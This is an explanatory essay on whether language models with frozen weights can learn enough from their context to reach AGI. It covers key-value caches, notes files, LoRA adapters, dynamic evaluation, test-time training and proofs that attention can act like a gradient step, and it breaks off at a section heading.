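# Can a model with frozen weights learn enough from its context to reach AGI, or must its weights change as it works?

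## Two places where a model can store what it learns

A language model is a neural network that predicts text. Its behaviour depends on its weights (also called parameters), the billions of numbers set during training. Companies normally stop changing the weights before they release a model, so what users tell it does not alter them. A model whose weights are fixed in this way is called frozen. It can still learn while it works, but only through its context, which is the text and other tokens it can read when it produces its next token, including its own notes and earlier output.

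The dispute is over whether that is enough for AGI (artificial general intelligence), which here means an AI system that can do the full range of human cognitive work. A lot of that work depends on things people learn after they start a job. An AI doing it would need continual learning, the ability to keep gaining knowledge and skills during use without losing earlier ones. According to *Teaching AI to learn*, an explainer from the AI news outlet Transformer, many researchers see the lack of this ability as a big obstacle to general-purpose AI, if not the biggest.

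Forecasts of AGI depend on whether a model's weights must change during use. If frozen models can reach AGI through context, most of the remaining work looks like what AI companies already do: longer contexts, better software around the model, and more training before release. If the weights must change, forecasters also have to guess when someone will make that work reliably. This wouldn't necessarily delay AGI, since *Are we in a continual learning overhang*, a forum essay, argues that weight-based learning may be closer than people commonly assume, which would make the path to AGI shorter than expected. Safety testing also depends on the answer, because the results of tests run before release may not hold once the weights change.

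### Prediction, gradient steps and attention

A model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, it assigns a probability to every possible next token. Software picks one, appends it and runs the model again. Training uses the same set-up on existing text, where the right next token is already known, and scores the model with a loss:

$$L(\theta) = -\sum_t \log p_\theta(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1})$$

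Here $\theta$ stands for all the weights and $x_t$ for the token at position $t$. The loss is low when the model gives high probability to the tokens that come next in the text. A gradient step moves each weight a little in the direction that would lower the loss: $\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta \nabla L(\theta)$, where the small number $\eta$ sets the size of the move. Training repeats this over trillions of tokens.

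The formula also allows gradient steps after release. Test-time training takes these steps during use, on data the model receives then. Its oldest form for language models is dynamic evaluation, in which the model predicts the next stretch of text and then takes a gradient step on it. The training signal can also come from success or failure at a task, as in reinforcement learning. In self-play, a system plays against itself and updates its weights on the results.

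Context works through attention. Nearly all current language models are transformers, networks made of a stack of layers, and in each layer the network multiplies the current token's vector by three weight matrices to get a query $q$, a key $k$ and a value $v$. It then computes

$$o_t = \mathrm{softmax}\left(\frac{q_t K^\top}{\sqrt{d_h}}\right) V$$

where $K$ and $V$ hold the keys and values of every token so far and $d_h$ is the length of one key. The query scores each key, the softmax turns the scores into shares that add up to one, and the output is the average of the values in those shares. The matrices that produce queries, keys and values are weights, the same for every user. $K$ and $V$ depend on the text. The software saves them so as not to recompute them for each new token, and this store is the key-value cache.

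The cache grows with every token. Singh (2026), in *The KV Cache Is the New Memory Wall*, gives its size as 327,680 bytes per token for Llama-3-70B, an open model with 70 billion weights. At that rate, a context of 128,000 tokens takes 42 gigabytes and a million tokens take 328, more than twice the 140 gigabytes of the weights themselves. Arguments based on these figures go out of date quickly, though. In *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), the Chinese company DeepSeek reports a main cache of 890 bytes per token, 437 times smaller than in the company's first model. Computation per generated token rises by only a quarter as the context grows from about 4,000 tokens to a million.

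The cache is one example of state, which is everything a running model carries from one step to the next apart from its weights. Recurrent networks instead carry a state of fixed size. *Memory for Large Language Models* (Zhoubian, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of such designs, explains that a cache preserves each token in detail but becomes hard to extend indefinitely, while a fixed-size state can cover a very long sequence but has to compress it.

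State also affects how much a frozen model can compute. Each token passes through a fixed number of layers, which limits how many computing steps can happen one after another (serial depth). A model can get around part of this limit by writing out its reasoning as tokens and reading them back, which is called a chain of thought. Long chains of thought, repeated attempts at one problem, and search are all forms of test-time compute, which is computation done while answering.

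### Experience enters through the context or the weights

In *Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?*, Mirtaheri, Armandpour and colleagues (2026) write a model as a policy, $\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid c)$, which is a probability distribution over what the model does next, given its weights $\theta$ and its context $c$. With the architecture fixed, experience can change behaviour by changing $c$ or $\theta$. In-context learning is improvement that comes from $c$ while $\theta$ stays fixed, whereas test-time training changes $\theta$. An ordinary key-value cache is not a third route, because the weights and context determine its contents.

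A coding agent is a language model inside a harness, the software that controls what the model sees, what it may do and what it keeps between steps. Suppose that on Monday an agent edits a file in a company's `schema` folder and the tests fail with a misleading error. After an hour it finds that they failed because it hadn't run a certain script after the edit. Anyone who edits that folder has to run the script, but nobody ever wrote this down. On Friday a new task involves the same folder.

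**Keeping Monday's transcript in context.** Suppose Monday's session ran to 500,000 tokens, half of the million-token window that Google Cloud's *Long context* describes as standard for the Gemini models. The whole episode is then available on Friday, including details that seemed unimportant at the time. But the harness has to send the transcript again, because the provider's cache will have expired. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, keeps cached context for five minutes or an hour. On Claude Fable 5.2, it charges 20 cents per million tokens for re-reading cached context, a fortieth of the normal input price. At these rates, loading the transcript into the five-minute cache costs about 5 dollars, and each later step costs about 10 cents while the cache stays valid. The total for a hundred steps is roughly 15 dollars, although the useful knowledge in the transcript would fit in one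 sentence.

Someone could store the cache itself from Monday to Friday. For personal assistants, the figures in *KV-LTM* (2026) imply that this would take more than a terabyte per user per year for an 8-billion-parameter model with a conventional cache. A model with different weights also couldn't use the saved cache.

**Writing the rule in a notes file.** Coding agents mostly do this today. Anthropic's *How Claude remembers your project* explains that every Claude Code session starts with a fresh context, into which the harness loads files of instructions that users wrote and notes that the model wrote for itself. The rule takes up a few dozen tokens per session. However, only the first 200 lines or 25 kilobytes of the model's own notes load at the start, and according to the guide, the model follows long instruction files less reliably.

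A notes file can hold only what somebody noticed and put into words, and such files have a mixed record. Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating AGENTS.md*, tested four coding agents with and without them and found no general gain in success, while costs rose by over 20%. The agents did follow the instructions, and the files were useful for specifying non-standard practices, such as Monday's rule. A smaller study of three Python codebases, *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (2026), also detected no gain in correctness, although loading notes selectively reduced wasted runs of the full test suite.

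**Training a LoRA adapter.** A LoRA adapter is a small set of trainable weights added to a frozen model. *LoRA* (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2021) replaces a weight matrix $W_0$ with $W_0 + BA$, where $B$ and $A$ are long, thin matrices, and trains only $B$ and $A$. If their shorter dimension, called the rank, is 4, adapting a square matrix with 12,288 rows means training about 98,000 numbers instead of 151 million. On GPT-3, this cut the file for each adapted version from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes. The operator can add $BA$ into $W_0$ once, so that the adapter adds no computation per token, and subtract it again to switch tasks. Merging makes it harder to batch requests that need different adapters.

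**Changing the full weights.** This gives the model the most capacity to store what it learns and adds no compute to later tokens. It also carries the greatest risk of catastrophic forgetting, in which a network loses earlier abilities when trained on new data because the same weights serve every task. In *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning*, Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues (2025) taught a 1.3-billion-parameter model 1,000 trivia facts in sequence, filling each training batch with paraphrases of a single fact. The model's score on NaturalQuestions, a separate set of questions, fell by 89% after training all the weights, by 71% with LoRA, and by 11% when they updated only the few memory slots most specific to each fact. The model was small, and the test was harsh because they didn't mix in older data, the usual way to reduce forgetting. But a model that learns a single rule while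 working would also be training on a small, narrow batch.

| Where the rule is | Persistence until Friday | Cost per later token | Capacity | Risk of forgetting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transcript in context | Only if the harness resends it or stores the cache | Highest of the four | The context window, often a million tokens | Old abilities stay in the weights; old text drops out when the window fills |
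| Notes file | Yes, even if the company switches models | Small | A few hundred lines at the start of a session | Loses whatever nobody wrote down |
| LoRA adapter | Yes, for the same base model | None once merged | Small next to the full model | High in Lin and colleagues' test |
| Full weights | Yes, until a new model replaces this one | None | Largest | Highest in the same test |

A model can also forget what it learns in context. *Understanding Generalization and Forgetting in In-Context Continual Learning* (2026) points out that several tasks in one context can interfere with each other even though no weights change. Some designs fall between context and weights. *Cartridges* (2025) uses gradient steps to train a small key-value cache on a body of text without changing the model's weights. The cache matched in-context learning on hard long-context tests while using 38.6 times less memory.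 Whether the cache counts as context or as weights is partly a matter of taste.

Storing a rule is the easy case. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026) argues that the aim of continual learning is a model that becomes more competent as the world changes, but that the field treats it as a problem of managing context and limiting forgetting. An engineer who has spent eight months in the codebase has more than a list of rules, and the disagreement is about this sort of competence.

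### Three readings of "suffice"

"A frozen model suffices" can mean that one could do the job in principle. On this reading, there is a single setting of $\theta$ such that, for any experience the job might bring, putting the experience into $c$ works as well as training on it would. Similarly, a computer can run new programs when the contents of its memory change, even though its processor stays the same. Proofs that a prompt can have the same effect as a change of weights bear on this reading, as do limits on what a fixed network can compute.

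It can also mean that ordinary training would produce such a model. Even if suitable weights exist, gradient steps on next-token prediction, followed by reinforcement learning, may not reach them. The model would have to come out of training already able to turn months of raw experience into skill, and it isn't obvious where training examples of that length would come from.

Or it can mean that the approach would be practical at a realistic cost. *When Memories Get Good*, another forum essay, argues roughly this, saying that context plus memory can replace weight updates for most practical purposes. The price depends heavily on how compactly tokens can represent experience. Epoch AI's *The huge potential implications of long context inference* estimates that a million tokens hold at most half an hour of computer work recorded as screenshots, and that eight months would need 10 billion. If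 text and audio are enough, around 40 million tokens might cover several months. At 20 cents per million tokens, re-reading the whole record would cost $2,000 for every step the agent takes if it is stored as screenshots, or $8 if it is stored as text and audio.

People who seem to disagree are often answering different readings of the question. A theorist may be right that a frozen transformer can run a learning algorithm in its state, and an engineer may also be right that the agent repeated Monday's mistake on Friday. The sections that follow state which reading is at issue. Weight updates have to pass the same tests, and an update that teaches the agent the schema rule but damages its general knowledge fails the practical test.

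## Dynamic evaluation: training on text while reading it, 2010 to 2025

A model with frozen weights can keep assigning a tiny probability to an unfamiliar name each time it recurs in a text. In 2010, Mikolov, Karafiát and colleagues proposed in *Recurrent neural network based language model* that the network should keep training while it processes the test text. They reasoned that long-term memory should be stored in the network's weights because its activations change too quickly to hold it. This method, now called dynamic evaluation, provides the longest-running evidence on whether a model can learn something by updating its weights during use that it doesn't learn from context, although nearly all of that evidence concerns how well the model predicts the next token.

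### Score first, then update

Krause, Kahembwe and colleagues (2017), in *Dynamic Evaluation of Neural Sequence Models*, cut a long text into short segments $s_1, s_2, \dots$ and run a loop over them, starting from the weights $\theta_0$ that ordinary training produced:

1. Predict segment $s_i$ with the current weights $\theta_{i-1}$ and record the loss $L(s_i)$.
2. Take a gradient step on that loss: $\theta_i = \theta_{i-1} - \eta \nabla L(s_i)$.
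3. Move on to $s_{i+1}$ and predict it with $\theta_i$.

Dynamic evaluation records the loss on each segment before updating the weights on it, so it can train on the test text without cheating. The probability of a whole text is a product of conditional probabilities, $p(s_1)\,p(s_2 \mid s_1)\cdots$, and each factor may use everything that came earlier. A frozen model with a long context uses the same earlier text. Scoring $s_i$ again with $\theta_i$, the weights after training on $s_i$, would be cheating.

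Data compression gives another way to check this. A good predictor can compress text. A receiver who has already decoded the first $i-1$ segments can repeat the same gradient steps and arrive at the same weights, so the sender doesn't have to transmit anything extra.

Suppose a novel introduces a character with an odd name, and one weight $w$ sets the probability that the name comes next at a certain kind of place, $p = 1/(1+e^{-w})$. After training, $w = -3$ and $p$ is 4.7%. When the name first appears, the loss is $-\ln 0.047 = 3.05$ nats (the unit of loss when the logarithm is natural), and its gradient is $p - 1 = -0.953$. With $\eta = 0.5$, the step moves $w$ to $-2.52$ and $p$ to 7.4%, so the loss at the next appearance is 2.60 nats instead of 3.05. After three appearances, $p$ is about 17%.

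If some other word comes next, the first update makes the prediction worse by about 0.03 nats. The update therefore improves predictions on average if the name appears in more than about 6% of such places. Real networks share weights between words, so one update also affects the predictions for other words. In Mikolov and colleagues' example, frequent mentions of "dog" raise the probability of "cat".

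### Recurrent networks and the first transformers

Mikolov and colleagues reported perplexity, which is $e$ raised to the average loss and can be read as the number of equally likely words the model is choosing between. On newspaper text, updating the weights reduced the perplexity of a mix of three recurrent networks from 151 to 128. In the speech recogniser they were building, it reduced the share of wrong words only from 11.6% to 11.3%. On a second test set, updating raised a combined system's errors from 15.5% to 16.3%. They attributed this to the sentences in that set not following one another, which meant that what the model learned from earlier sentences wasn't relevant to later ones.

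Krause and colleagues made the method much stronger. They updated after every five words instead of every word, scaled each weight's step by the typical size of its gradients during training, and pulled the weights back towards their original values so that old updates would fade:

$$\theta_i = \theta_{i-1} - \eta\,\frac{\nabla L(s_i)}{\sqrt{MS_g}+\epsilon} + \lambda(\theta_0 - \theta_{i-1})$$

Here $MS_g$ is the mean squared gradient from training, $\epsilon$ is a small constant for stability, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the pull. The final version also scaled the pull separately for each weight. On Penn Treebank, a standard set of newspaper text, a plain recurrent network scored 85.6 with its weights frozen, 76.2 with the 2010 method and 71.7 with all the changes.

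They also compared updating the weights with using a neural cache, which stores past hidden states along with the words that followed them and raises the probability of words that followed similar states. The cache is an early relative of attention over a long context. On WikiText-2, a set of Wikipedia articles, updating the weights lowered a strong recurrent network's perplexity from 66.1 to 44.3, while the cache had lowered that of nearly the same network from 65.8 to 52.0.

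*Dynamic Evaluation of Transformer Language Models* (Krause, Kahembwe and colleagues, 2019) tested whether weight updates still helped transformers, whose attention might have made them redundant. The model was Transformer-XL, which could attend to thousands of earlier characters. Updates lowered its perplexity from 18.1 to 16.4 on a larger set of Wikipedia articles. On character-level Wikipedia text, they cut the loss by about 5%, from 0.993 to 0.940 bits per character, whereas the 2017 method had cut a recurrent network's loss on almost the same data by 13%. So attention already provided some, but not all, of the benefit that updates gave the older networks.

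### Retrieved documents and longer contexts

Hardt and Sun (2023), in *Test-Time Training on Nearest Neighbors for Large Language Models*, trained the model on documents similar to the test text instead of on the test text itself. For each test passage, their system finds the 50 most similar documents in the Pile, a training collection of 210 million sequences. It trains on each document once, closest first, then predicts the passage and restores the original weights. With the smallest GPT-2 model (117 million weights), this reduced the loss by about 20%, and most of the gain came from the first 20 documents. On computer code, the loss fell by over 60%.

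The system used the test passage to find the neighbours, which might have leaked information about the text it had to predict. Hardt and Sun checked for this by retrieving with only the first half of each passage and scoring only the second half. The results usually changed by less than 1%.

They stress that the updates greatly narrowed the gap between the small GPT-2 and GPT-Neo, a model over ten times larger. But GPT-Neo had trained on the whole Pile, and GPT-2 on only some of the kinds of text in it, so retrieval partly supplied material that GPT-2 had missed. Placing the same neighbours in the context instead of training on them helped little overall. This was a weak test of learning from context, since GPT-2 can read only about a thousand tokens at a time and nobody had trained it to use retrieved text.

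Rannen-Triki, Bornschein and colleagues at Google DeepMind made a fairer comparison in *Revisiting Dynamic Evaluation* (2024). They trained transformers with 150 million to 1 billion weights on web text, then tested them on 100 books from before 1919, read as a continuous sequence of 11.8 million tokens. They varied the context length (512 or 2,048 tokens), how often the model updated its weights, and how many similar books it had trained on beforehand (none, 1,000 or 10,000). This let them compare which set-up gave the lowest loss for a given amount of computation.

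The better use of computation depended on how unfamiliar the books were. A short context with updates was better for a model trained only on web text, but once the model had trained on 10,000 similar books, a longer context was better for the same amount of computation. Updates reduced the loss in every case, including for the largest models, and the short-context models needed less memory.

Rannen-Triki and colleagues suggest that weights are better at holding style and topic, while context is better at capturing details. If that's right, the schema rule from the previous section belongs in the context, and the codebase's overall style might belong in the weights.

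In their tests, the model predicted text better when its weights were reset at the start of each book, discarding what it had learned, than when updates accumulated over all 100 books. This is awkward for anyone who hopes that dynamic evaluation will grow into continual learning. The frozen model's loss was 2.26 nats per token, compared with 2.23 with accumulated updates and about 2.2 with resets. Just after a change of book, the model that kept its updates often did worse than the frozen one because it had specialised in the previous books.

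### A tenfold larger model?

The best-known case for reviving the method is Gwern Branwen's note *Dynamic Evaluation* (2023), which he has since revised. Branwen, a pseudonymous essayist on AI, tentatively interprets the results of Hardt and Sun and of Rannen-Triki and colleagues as suggesting that the benefits "are equivalent to a 10× scale-up?" Both studies leave this estimate uncertain. In Hardt and Sun's work, the updates narrowed the gap to the larger model without closing it, and they relied on a terabyte of retrieved documents. Rannen-Triki and colleagues found that small models with updates could match and sometimes beat larger frozen ones, but their largest model was only about seven times the size of their smallest.

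Branwen's second argument doesn't depend on that figure. A frozen transformer reading a long history has to get the effect of a weight update through attention, so each new token must attend to the whole stored history, even with a key-value cache. Updated weights already hold that effect, so later tokens need no extra computation for it. He suggests that a model with updates might therefore need only a few thousand tokens of context to match a frozen model that needs millions. He expects the advantage to grow with scale, partly by analogy with scaling laws from board games.

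In the same note, he concedes that a large enough context without weight updates will beat a short context with them, since attention does something loosely like gradient descent. His case is therefore mainly about cost, the third reading of "suffice" set out earlier. In *Guardian Angels* (2025), an essay proposing personal models that train continually on their user's data, he also concedes that fine-tuning on data works less well than having the same data in context. He says this is because a gradient step tends to memorise an item in a single form, which a differently worded question may fail to trigger, while attention processes the same tokens in many ways. He therefore proposes training the model on paraphrases and on questions it writes for itself.

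In *Can Language Models Learn While They Think?*, Saka (2026) tested part of this on current open models, taking one gradient step per 128 tokens. With frozen weights, Qwen3-1.7B had a loss on 20 books of 3.093 nats with a 2,000-token window and 3.091 with a window of about 32,000 tokens. Updating the weights while using the shorter window reduced the loss to 2.922. This supports Branwen's claim that a short context with updates can beat a much longer one. But the longer window barely helped this small model, so the result is weak evidence about models that use their context well.

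Saka also found that models in which most attention layers are replaced by recurrent ones gained less than 1%, compared with 5 to 8% for ordinary transformers. The recurrent layers keep a matrix as their state and adjust it at every token by a rule much like a gradient step. Saka concludes that the state was already making the adaptation that the weight update would have added, which supports the view that state can replace weight changes.

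### End-to-End Test-Time Training

All these experiments started with models that had been trained as if their weights would stay fixed afterward. In *End-to-End Test-Time Training for Long Context*, Tandon, Dalal and colleagues (2025) instead train the model for the weight updates it will later make while reading.

Their model uses sliding-window attention, in which each token attends only to the 8,000 or so tokens before it. The computation per token then stops growing with the length of the text, but anything older must be stored in the weights. After every 1,000 tokens or so, the model takes a gradient step on its next-token loss, changing only the MLP layers (the parts of a transformer that process each token separately) in the last quarter of the network. Updating the attention layers as well made training unstable. In a 24-layer model, updating one or three layers gave too little capacity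 to store a long text, while updating twelve was hardly better than updating six. Each updated layer also has a second MLP that stays frozen, to protect what the model learned in pretraining.

With $b$ tokens per batch and $\ell_t$ for the loss on token $t$, the update during reading is the inner loop:

$$W_i = W_{i-1} - \eta\,\frac{1}{b}\sum_{t \in \text{batch } i} \nabla \ell_t(W_{i-1})$$

Before release, an outer loop looks for the best starting weights $W_0$ by minimising the loss that the model incurs while it is updating:

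$$\mathcal{L}(W_0) = \frac{1}{T}\sum_i \sum_{t \in \text{batch } i} \ell_t(W_{i-1})$$

Ordinary training minimises the same sum with $W_0$ in place of every $W_{i-1}$. The outer loop must account for how a change in $W_0$ alters all the later gradient steps, so it computes gradients of gradients. This is a kind of meta-learning, or learning to learn.

The researchers tested how much the starting weights matter using a toy transformer with no attention, which can see only the current token. Updates barely helped it when it started from ordinary weights, but the same kind of updates brought it almost level with full attention over 128 tokens when it started from meta-learned weights. The older experiments may therefore understate what updating can do.

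The main test used models with 3 billion weights and contexts of up to 128,000 tokens. At the maximum length, sliding-window attention alone had the highest loss of the methods compared. Adding the updates to it gave the lowest loss, slightly below that of full attention. With the updates, the model also processed a 128,000-token prompt 2.7 times faster than with full attention.

Most of the model's lead over full attention, though, comes from early in the text, including the first 1,000 tokens, before the model has made any update. Tandon and colleagues suggest that this is because full attention needs weights that suit every position in a long text, while their model's weights only have to suit the next stretch. The updates themselves keep the model from falling behind as the text gets longer, which is what happens with a plain sliding window.

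Exact recall is where the method fails. In the simplest test, the model has to find a pass-key hidden in a long irrelevant text:

| Length of text (tokens) | Share inside the 8K window | Full attention | Sliding window only | Sliding window with updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8K | 100% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 16K | 50% | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| 32K | 25% | 1.00 | 0.26 | 0.24 |
| 64K | 13% | 1.00 | 0.13 | 0.13 |
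| 128K | 6% | 0.99 | 0.07 | 0.06 |

The scores in the last column follow the share of the text that the window covers. The model found the key when it was inside the window and almost never otherwise, so the weights had kept essentially nothing of it. Tandon and colleagues accept this loss as a consequence of compression, which drops details that seem irrelevant. But a pass-key in a novel or an unwritten rule about a `schema` folder can seem irrelevant until someone needs it.

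Later designs suggest that this limit on learning in weights isn't fixed. *Rethinking Expressivity and Efficiency in Test-Time Training* (2026) uses a more precise update rule in models of up to 1.3 billion weights, and reports over 90% accuracy on a pass-key test at eight times the training length.

Slow training is another obstacle. Tandon and colleagues' method trains 3.4 times slower than full attention at a context of 8,000 tokens, and companies do most of their pretraining at such short lengths. In *In-Place Test-Time Training*, Feng, Luo and colleagues (2026) avoid training from scratch by adding updates to an existing model. With comparatively little further training, they improved the results of a 4-billion-weight Qwen model on tasks with contexts of up to 128,000 tokens.

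### Why commercial services dropped it

Branwen blames the method's decline on a preference for models that are simple to deploy, on proprietary cloud services, and on a focus on throughput over quality. Of these, throughput matters most. To produce a token, a chip has to read the model's weights from memory. A service can use each read for many users by processing their requests in one batch, because they all use the same weights. Krause and colleagues pointed out in 2017 that dynamic evaluation needs a separate set of weights for every sequence in a batch. For Llama-3-70B, each separate set would take as much memory as a conventional key-value cache for about 430,000 tokens.

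A service could let everyone's text update one shared copy of the model, but one customer's documents would then change the answers other customers get. The book experiment also suggests that each new user would start with a model tuned to somebody else. Mistakes would also be hard to remove. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* points out that an operator can delete a harmful document from a memory store, but nobody knows how to reliably remove a harmful pattern from the weights.

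Giving each user a separate LoRA adapter avoids most of this. An operator can delete a user's entire adapter, and servers can still batch requests if the adapters are kept separate from the model's weights. Krause and colleagues tested an early version of this idea by adding a matrix of 250,000 numbers to a network with 46 million weights and training only that matrix, which kept about two-thirds of the gain.

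Training the adapter still takes a lot of time and memory. Derehag (2026), in *Online Learning for LLMs*, measured this on a 1.5-billion-weight model with an adapter of about a million weights. Serving six 64-token answers took 30 seconds with the model frozen and 77 seconds with an adapter update after each answer. Peak memory during serving rose from 3 to 16 gibibytes. The adapter takes only a few megabytes. Most of the increase comes from intermediate results for the whole prompt and answer, which the server has to keep to compute the gradient. Derehag ran one user at a time on unoptimised code, so a real service might do better, but it can't serve other customers with memory that an update is using.

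Saka reports a smaller slowdown, with updating taking 1.34 to 1.49 times as long as running the frozen model. But the frozen model also recomputed its whole window for every chunk instead of using a cache, so the comparison understates how much updating slows the model down.

Meanwhile, relying on context with frozen weights became more practical. Context windows grew from a few hundred tokens to a million, and prompting let one set of weights serve every user. Companies had little reason to use memory on separate weights for each user unless those weights did something that context couldn't.

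### Lower loss and general ability

Across models, lower loss usually goes with greater ability, which is why a tenfold scale-up sounds impressive. A larger model predicts better partly because it has learned more and reasons better. A model updated as it reads can reach the same loss by adapting to an author's vocabulary and habits, which won't help it with a hard problem in another document.

Average loss also barely changes when a model forgets a detail that a task may depend on. If a 128,000-token record contains one crucial rule of ten tokens, and forgetting it raises the loss on each of those tokens by 5 nats, the average rises by 0.0004 nats. The updates in Saka's experiments lowered the loss by around 0.2 nats per token, so a model could forget hundreds of such rules and still have a clearly lower average loss than before.

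Saka's other tests show this gap. Qwen3.8-27B answered 87% of questions in a retrieval test when it could read the whole document and 40% when it saw only the last 2,000 tokens. When it first trained on the whole document and then answered from those 2,000 tokens, it got 38%. Qwen3.8-27B has recurrent layers, and the models with such layers had gained little from updates. But Qwen3-4B, an ordinary transformer, also regained no accuracy, even though updates had cut its loss on books by 8%.

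Training harder on the facts damaged the model. Saka trained Qwen3-4B on 30 facts, one after another, with 20 passes on each. Afterwards the model could recall only 23% of them when asked in different words, and its score on school-level maths problems fell from 86.5% to 48.5%. Much of the drop in the maths score came from answers in the wrong format, but with lenient marking it still fell from 86% to 72%.

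The choice of training signal seems to matter more than the size of the weight change. In another experiment, Saka put a rule in the prompt of an 8-billion-weight model and recorded its judgments, then trained an adapter to give the same judgments without the prompt. Over 100 trials, each using one of 24 possible rules, the adapter scored 0.83 on new cases, compared with 0.84 with the rule in the prompt, where chance is 0.5. In a similar test that trained some of the model's own weights instead of an adapter, maths scores changed by no more than noise, even though the weights moved further than they had for the 30 facts. Next-token prediction is convenient because any text can supply the training signal, but it rewards whatever makes the text easier to predict, which may have little to do with the task.

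## Proofs that a prompt can act like a weight change, 2020 to 2025

Saka's models with recurrent layers gained almost nothing from weight updates, apparently because their state was already adapting in much the same way. Several groups have tried to prove something more general, namely that reading text can do for a frozen model what a change of weights would do. In the notation used earlier, a model with weights $\theta$ that has read a context $c$ would answer a query $x$ as if it had read nothing and had different weights:

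$$\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid c, x) = \pi_{\theta+\Delta}(\cdot \mid x)$$

The proofs differ in which networks they cover and in whether a single change $\Delta$ has to work for every query or only for one. They mostly bear on the first reading of "suffice", which concerns what a frozen model could do in principle. In 2026, people replying to the researcher Steven Byrnes made a less formal version of the argument by pointing to the key-value cache.

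### Fast weights and GPT-3

The idea is older than transformers. In the early 1990s the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber worked on pairs of networks in which one programs the other. The slow network learns by gradient descent in the usual way. While it reads, it rewrites the weights of the second network, and these are the fast weights. For each token the slow network produces a key $k$, a value $v$ and a query $q$, and the fast weight matrix $M$ changes and produces an output as follows:

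$$M_t = M_{t-1} + v_t k_t^\top, \qquad y_t = M_t q_t$$

The product $v_t k_t^\top$ is a matrix that holds every entry of $v_t$ multiplied by every entry of $k_t$. Multiplying out gives $y_t = \sum_{s \le t} v_s (k_s^\top q_t)$, so each value $v_s$ is weighted by how well its key $k_s$ matches the query $q_t$. This is attention without the softmax, usually called linear attention. Schlag, Irie and Schmidhuber (2021) showed in *Linear Transformers Are Secretly Fast Weight Programmers* that linear attention and fast weight programmers are formally equivalent.

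So $M$ is both state and a set of weights. It is state because it depends on the text and starts afresh with each new one, and it is a set of weights because the network multiplies its input by $M$. *Neural Differential Equations for Learning to Program Neural Nets* (2022) uses both descriptions when it calls the fast weight matrix a short-term memory.

The equivalence also exposed a weakness. A matrix whose keys have $d$ entries can keep at most $d$ keys fully apart, and after that, looking up one value brings back bits of others. Adding is also a poor way to correct something. If the network stores 2 under a key of length 1 and later stores 5 under the same key, it reads back 7. Schlag and colleagues therefore replaced the addition with the delta rule, which first looks up what the key currently returns and then writes only the difference:

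$$M_t = M_{t-1} + \beta_t (v_t - M_{t-1} k_t) k_t^\top$$

With $\beta_t = 1$ the network now reads back 5. The update is exactly a gradient step on the squared error $\tfrac{1}{2}\lVert M k_t - v_t \rVert^2$, with $\beta_t$ as the step size. *Going Beyond Linear Transformers with Recurrent Fast Weight Programmers* (2021) gives the memory problem as the reason for the change.

In 2020, Brown and colleagues at OpenAI found that GPT-3 could do a new task from a few worked examples in the prompt, without any change to its weights. Behrouz, Razaviyayn and colleagues (2025), in *Nested Learning*, trace the term "in-context learning" to that work. Before GPT-3, adapting a model to a task normally meant training it on labelled examples. If a prompt has the same effect as that training, a company can adapt a model without changing its weights.

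### One attention layer as one gradient step

A linear attention layer can carry out a step of gradient descent on examples in its context, as von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues showed in *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent* (2022). Their learning problem is to fit a linear model $y = Wx$ to examples $(x_i, y_i)$. If the loss is half the sum of the squared errors, one gradient step from starting weights $W_0$ gives

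$$W_1 = W_0 + \eta \sum_i (y_i - W_0 x_i)\, x_i^\top$$

and the prediction for a new input $x$ is then

$$W_1 x = W_0 x + \eta \sum_i (y_i - W_0 x_i)\,(x_i^\top x)$$

The last sum is linear attention, with the new input as the query, each $x_i$ as a key, and each error, scaled by $\eta$, as a value. If every token holds an input together with its answer, fixed matrices can extract the inputs to use as keys and queries and compute the errors to use as values. The layer's weights encode the step size and the starting guess, and they never change.

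Suppose the context contains the examples (1, 2) and (2, 4), the starting weight is 0, and the step size is 0.1.

- **By training:** the errors are 2 and 4, so the step adds 0.1 × (2×1 + 4×2) = 1 to the weight. For the query 3, the model predicts 1 × 3 = 3.
- **By attention:** the keys 1 and 2 match the query 3 with scores of 3 and 6, so the output is 0.1 × (2×3 + 4×6) = 3.

(Von Oswald and colleagues average the loss over the examples instead of summing it, which only rescales the step size.)

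The examples double the input, so the right answer is 6, and one step of this size gets halfway there. A second attention layer can use the remaining errors, 1 and 2, to bring the prediction to 4.5. Each further layer adds a step, so the network's depth limits the number of steps it can take in one pass. A step size of 0.2 would have given 6 in one step. The layer's weights encode the step size, so ordinary training can tune it.

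Given the same numbers, softmax attention instead turns the scores 3 and 6 into shares of about 5% and 95%, then averages 2 and 4 in those shares to get about 3.9. It can't reach 6, because an average of 2 and 4 is never more than 4. A single softmax layer used this way is closer to looking up similar examples than to fitting a line through them, although later layers can process its output further.

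These proofs don't show that training would find the right weights. *Transformers learn to implement preconditioned gradient descent for in-context learning* (2023) points out that transformers can implement many algorithms, but each one requires particular weights, and whether training reaches them is a separate question. That question is the second reading of "suffice", and answering it requires experiments.

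Von Oswald and colleagues found that a single linear attention layer learned through training to carry out one step of gradient descent. They trained it on an endless supply of random regression problems, mostly with ten examples each, and its predictions almost exactly matched those of one gradient step. When they corrected for scale and averaged the trained weights with the ones from their construction, the loss stayed the same. On inputs outside the training range, the layer and gradient descent got worse together.

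With more layers, the trained networks did better than plain gradient descent with one step per layer. Von Oswald and colleagues could match them with a variant of gradient descent that also rescales the inputs to correct for the curvature of the loss. *Transformers Learn to Achieve Second-Order Convergence Rates for In-Context Linear Regression* (2023) argues that transformers run a second-order method instead of gradient descent. Such a method uses the loss's curvature as well as its slope, so it needs fewer steps.

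Which of these is right matters little to the dispute about frozen models, since both are ways of learning from the context. The networks' training data matters more. They were trained only on regression problems, so learning to do regression was the only way to reduce their loss. A language model trained on web text has many other ways to reduce its loss, and might pick up a much patchier set of learning abilities. Von Oswald and colleagues expected their results to explain only part of in-context learning. When they added softmax and layer normalisation (which rescales vectors between layers), the trained networks still learned well but matched the construction less closely.

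### The context as an added matrix

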